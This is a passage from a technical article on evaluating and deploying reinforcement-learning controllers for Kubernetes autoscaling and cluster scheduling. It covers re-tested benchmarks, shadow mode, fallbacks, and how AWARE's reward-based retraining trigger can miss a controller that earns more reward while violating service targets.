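The clearest case is Rossi's autoscaler. The researchers first compared it with the simple threshold rule described earlier, which swings between extremes when readings arrive late. They then wrote a second comparator that follows the specification of the Kubernetes autoscaler, including its five-minute wait before removing replicas. The table shows how far the learned controller beat each comparator, in cost units, so a negative number means that the comparator was better.

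| Condition | Lead over the simple rule | Lead over the Kubernetes-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −86 | −32 |
| Readings ten seconds late | +965 | +23 |
| Some very slow requests | −106 | −52 |
| Deliberate errors in readings | −91 | −37 |

Almost all of the 965 units came from the simple rule's collapse. The lead of 23 also depends on the settings. Khilji and colleagues tried eight combinations of CPU target and waiting time, and the learned controller's lead under delay was never more than 62. At targets of 60% and above, the Kubernetes-style rule beat the learned controller even with late readings.

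In the other three conditions, however, the simple rule beat the learned controller by more than the Kubernetes-style rule did, presumably because waiting five minutes to remove replicas costs money when the readings are reliable. A production-grade rule is the right comparator because operators would run it, but it won't be the hardest to beat in every test.

The result also depended on whether the autoscaler kept learning during the test. Under delay, it beat the simple rule by 965 units with learning on but trailed it by 234 with its policy frozen. The researchers rejected the frozen version because it couldn't reproduce the published results even under normal conditions, but an operator who installs a trained policy and turns learning off would be running something like it.

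Part of DeepRM's lead came from the test itself. When a delayed decision no longer fitted the state of the cluster, the test replaced it with no action, which happened in 69% of steps for the method DeepRM was compared with. Using a fairer substitute for those decisions cut the lead by 63%, though DeepRM stayed ahead.

Decima did better against other schedulers. The original paper reports a 21% improvement over tuned rules on a real cluster, but the released code includes neither that cluster nor the strongest of those rules. Khilji and colleagues measured a 3.0% improvement over the best conventional scheduler in the released code. They then wrote a stronger scheduler that favours the job with the least work left, and Decima beat it in all four conditions. When readings were delayed, the result depended on the length of the delay. Decima won by a wide margin at the delay the researchers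 had chosen in advance, but at a quarter of that delay the simple comparator won 24 of 30 runs.

Khilji and colleagues conclude that the published comparisons can't settle whether learning is useful for managing computer systems, or whether these three controllers can cope with late and noisy readings. They blame incentives, saying that journals and conferences reward gains over convenient comparators. They may be right, but re-testing three systems, two of which share authors, can show that comparisons are weak but not why researchers chose them. The simulators also leave out much of what happens in a real cluster, such as programs on the same machine slowing each other down.

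All of these leads use measures the original researchers chose. The autoscaler's measure is a weighted cost that gives reconfigurations a weight of 0.01, so even a fair lead of 23 units wouldn't show that an operator would prefer the result. To judge that, the operator needs the separate measurements behind the total.

### Putting the controller into service

The simplest protection in operation is to report each metric separately and agree in advance how much worse each may get. A team might accept a new autoscaler only if it has no more SLO violations than the old rule, costs at most 5% more, and makes fewer than 100 changes a day. The metrics should include something the reward leaves out, such as complaints or lost orders. Training did not reward the controller for keeping these low, so problems with them are the most likely to go unnoticed.

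Before handing over control, the team can run the new controller in shadow mode, where it receives live readings and records what it would do while the old rule still runs the system. Cast AI, which sells tools for managing Kubernetes clusters, similarly lets customers apply scaling policies in a disabled mode and look at the recommendations before anything changes.

Shadow running reveals bad single decisions, such as removing replicas during an overload, but it is a poor guide to total cost or service quality. Suppose the service is short of capacity and the controller proposes two more replicas. Nobody adds them, so at the next step the service is still short and the controller proposes two more. After a minute the log shows proposals for eight extra replicas, when two might have been enough. The operator has to carry out some of the controller's decisions to measure their effect. The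 trials in commercial buildings did this by switching between the learned controller and the old rules every day.

A live controller also needs a fallback. This is usually the old rule, because the staff know how it behaves and it doesn't depend on training. But the controller and the fallback must not act at once. *OptScaler* (2023) describes an autoscaler that combines forecasts with reactions to current load. It warns that existing systems of this kind often run the forecasting and reactive parts independently and get conflicting decisions. It adds that noise in a metric such as CPU use can mislead both parts. A fallback that relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller may therefore be no help. Taking the larger of the two proposed replica counts would resolve the conflict safely in most cases, but the system would then run too many replicas whenever either proposal was too high.

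### AWARE and the cost of retraining

In *AWARE*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2023) built related safeguards into one system for Kubernetes. They first measured how FIRM, an existing learned autoscaler, behaves when conditions change. They ran it with 16 kinds of workload on a five-node cluster in a public cloud, using traffic recorded at Microsoft Azure.

When a trained policy was moved to a different application, its reward fell by 46% on average, and it needed about 230 training episodes to recover. Smaller changes also lowered the reward, by 13% when files were larger and by 22% when traffic shifted from light to heavy. The traffic shift required about 107 episodes of retraining. When the learner trained from scratch on live services, they had 56 times as many SLO violations in the first 100 episodes as services under a conventional rule, and still had about ten times as many after 300 episodes.

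AWARE therefore lets the ordinary Kubernetes autoscalers run the service while the learner trains offline. Once the learner earns as much reward as the autoscalers, it takes over and continues learning on the live system. Qiu and colleagues report that this reduced violations during training by a factor of 16.9 and raised CPU use by 47.5%.

To adapt faster, AWARE has a second network that summarises recent episodes as a short list of numbers describing the workload. The controller receives this list as an input. Similar workloads get similar lists, so the controller can reuse what it learned from them. AWARE adapted to new workloads 5.5 times as fast as a method that continues training the old policy.

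AWARE also stores every reward, calculates the average and variation of recent ones, and starts retraining when these miss the operator's targets. With this monitoring, the reward in service fell by less than 3.6%.

Both the handover and the retraining trigger depend on the written reward, so they can detect a controller that has become worse at earning it but not a reward that is wrong. AWARE uses FIRM's reward, which for each step is

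$$r = \alpha \cdot SP \cdot n + (1-\alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{n} RU_i$$

Here $SP$ is 1 if the service meets its target. If a response time misses its target, $SP$ is the target divided by the actual time. $RU_i$ is the use of resource $i$, and $n$ is the number of resources. With two resources and equal weights, a service that meets its target at 35% use of both scores 1.35, while one that takes twice as long as its target at 90% use of both scores 1.40. If a controller drifted from the first state to the second, its reward would rise and the trigger would not fire, even though every response time report would show a violation.

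The trigger can also raise false alarms. In the replica benchmark, traffic that needs six replicas instead of three doubles the penalty even if the controller handles it perfectly. An operator can avoid some false alarms by comparing the reward with what the old rule would probably have earned on the same traffic. The operator can catch the silent failures only by setting alarms on the metrics themselves.

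Little has been published about what operators have adopted since AWARE. In June 2026, Khilji and colleagues listed five kinds of task, from scaling and routing to placing services on machines, and did not report reinforcement learning as the normal production method for any of them. For scaling, their example of current practice is Google's Autopilot, which combines statistics from recent measurements with a model trained by supervised learning. A PlatformCon talk from the same month, *Beyond HPA, VPA, and KEDA* (2026), still compares a learned autoscaler with the standard ones to test whether the approach is feasible. Companies don't publish everything they run, so there may be deployments that neither source covers. Azure's Narya and its successor, which have chosen responses to predicted machine failures since 2019, fall outside the five tasks. Narya's designers could count interruptions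 directly, and they compared its actions on live machines before relying on the results.
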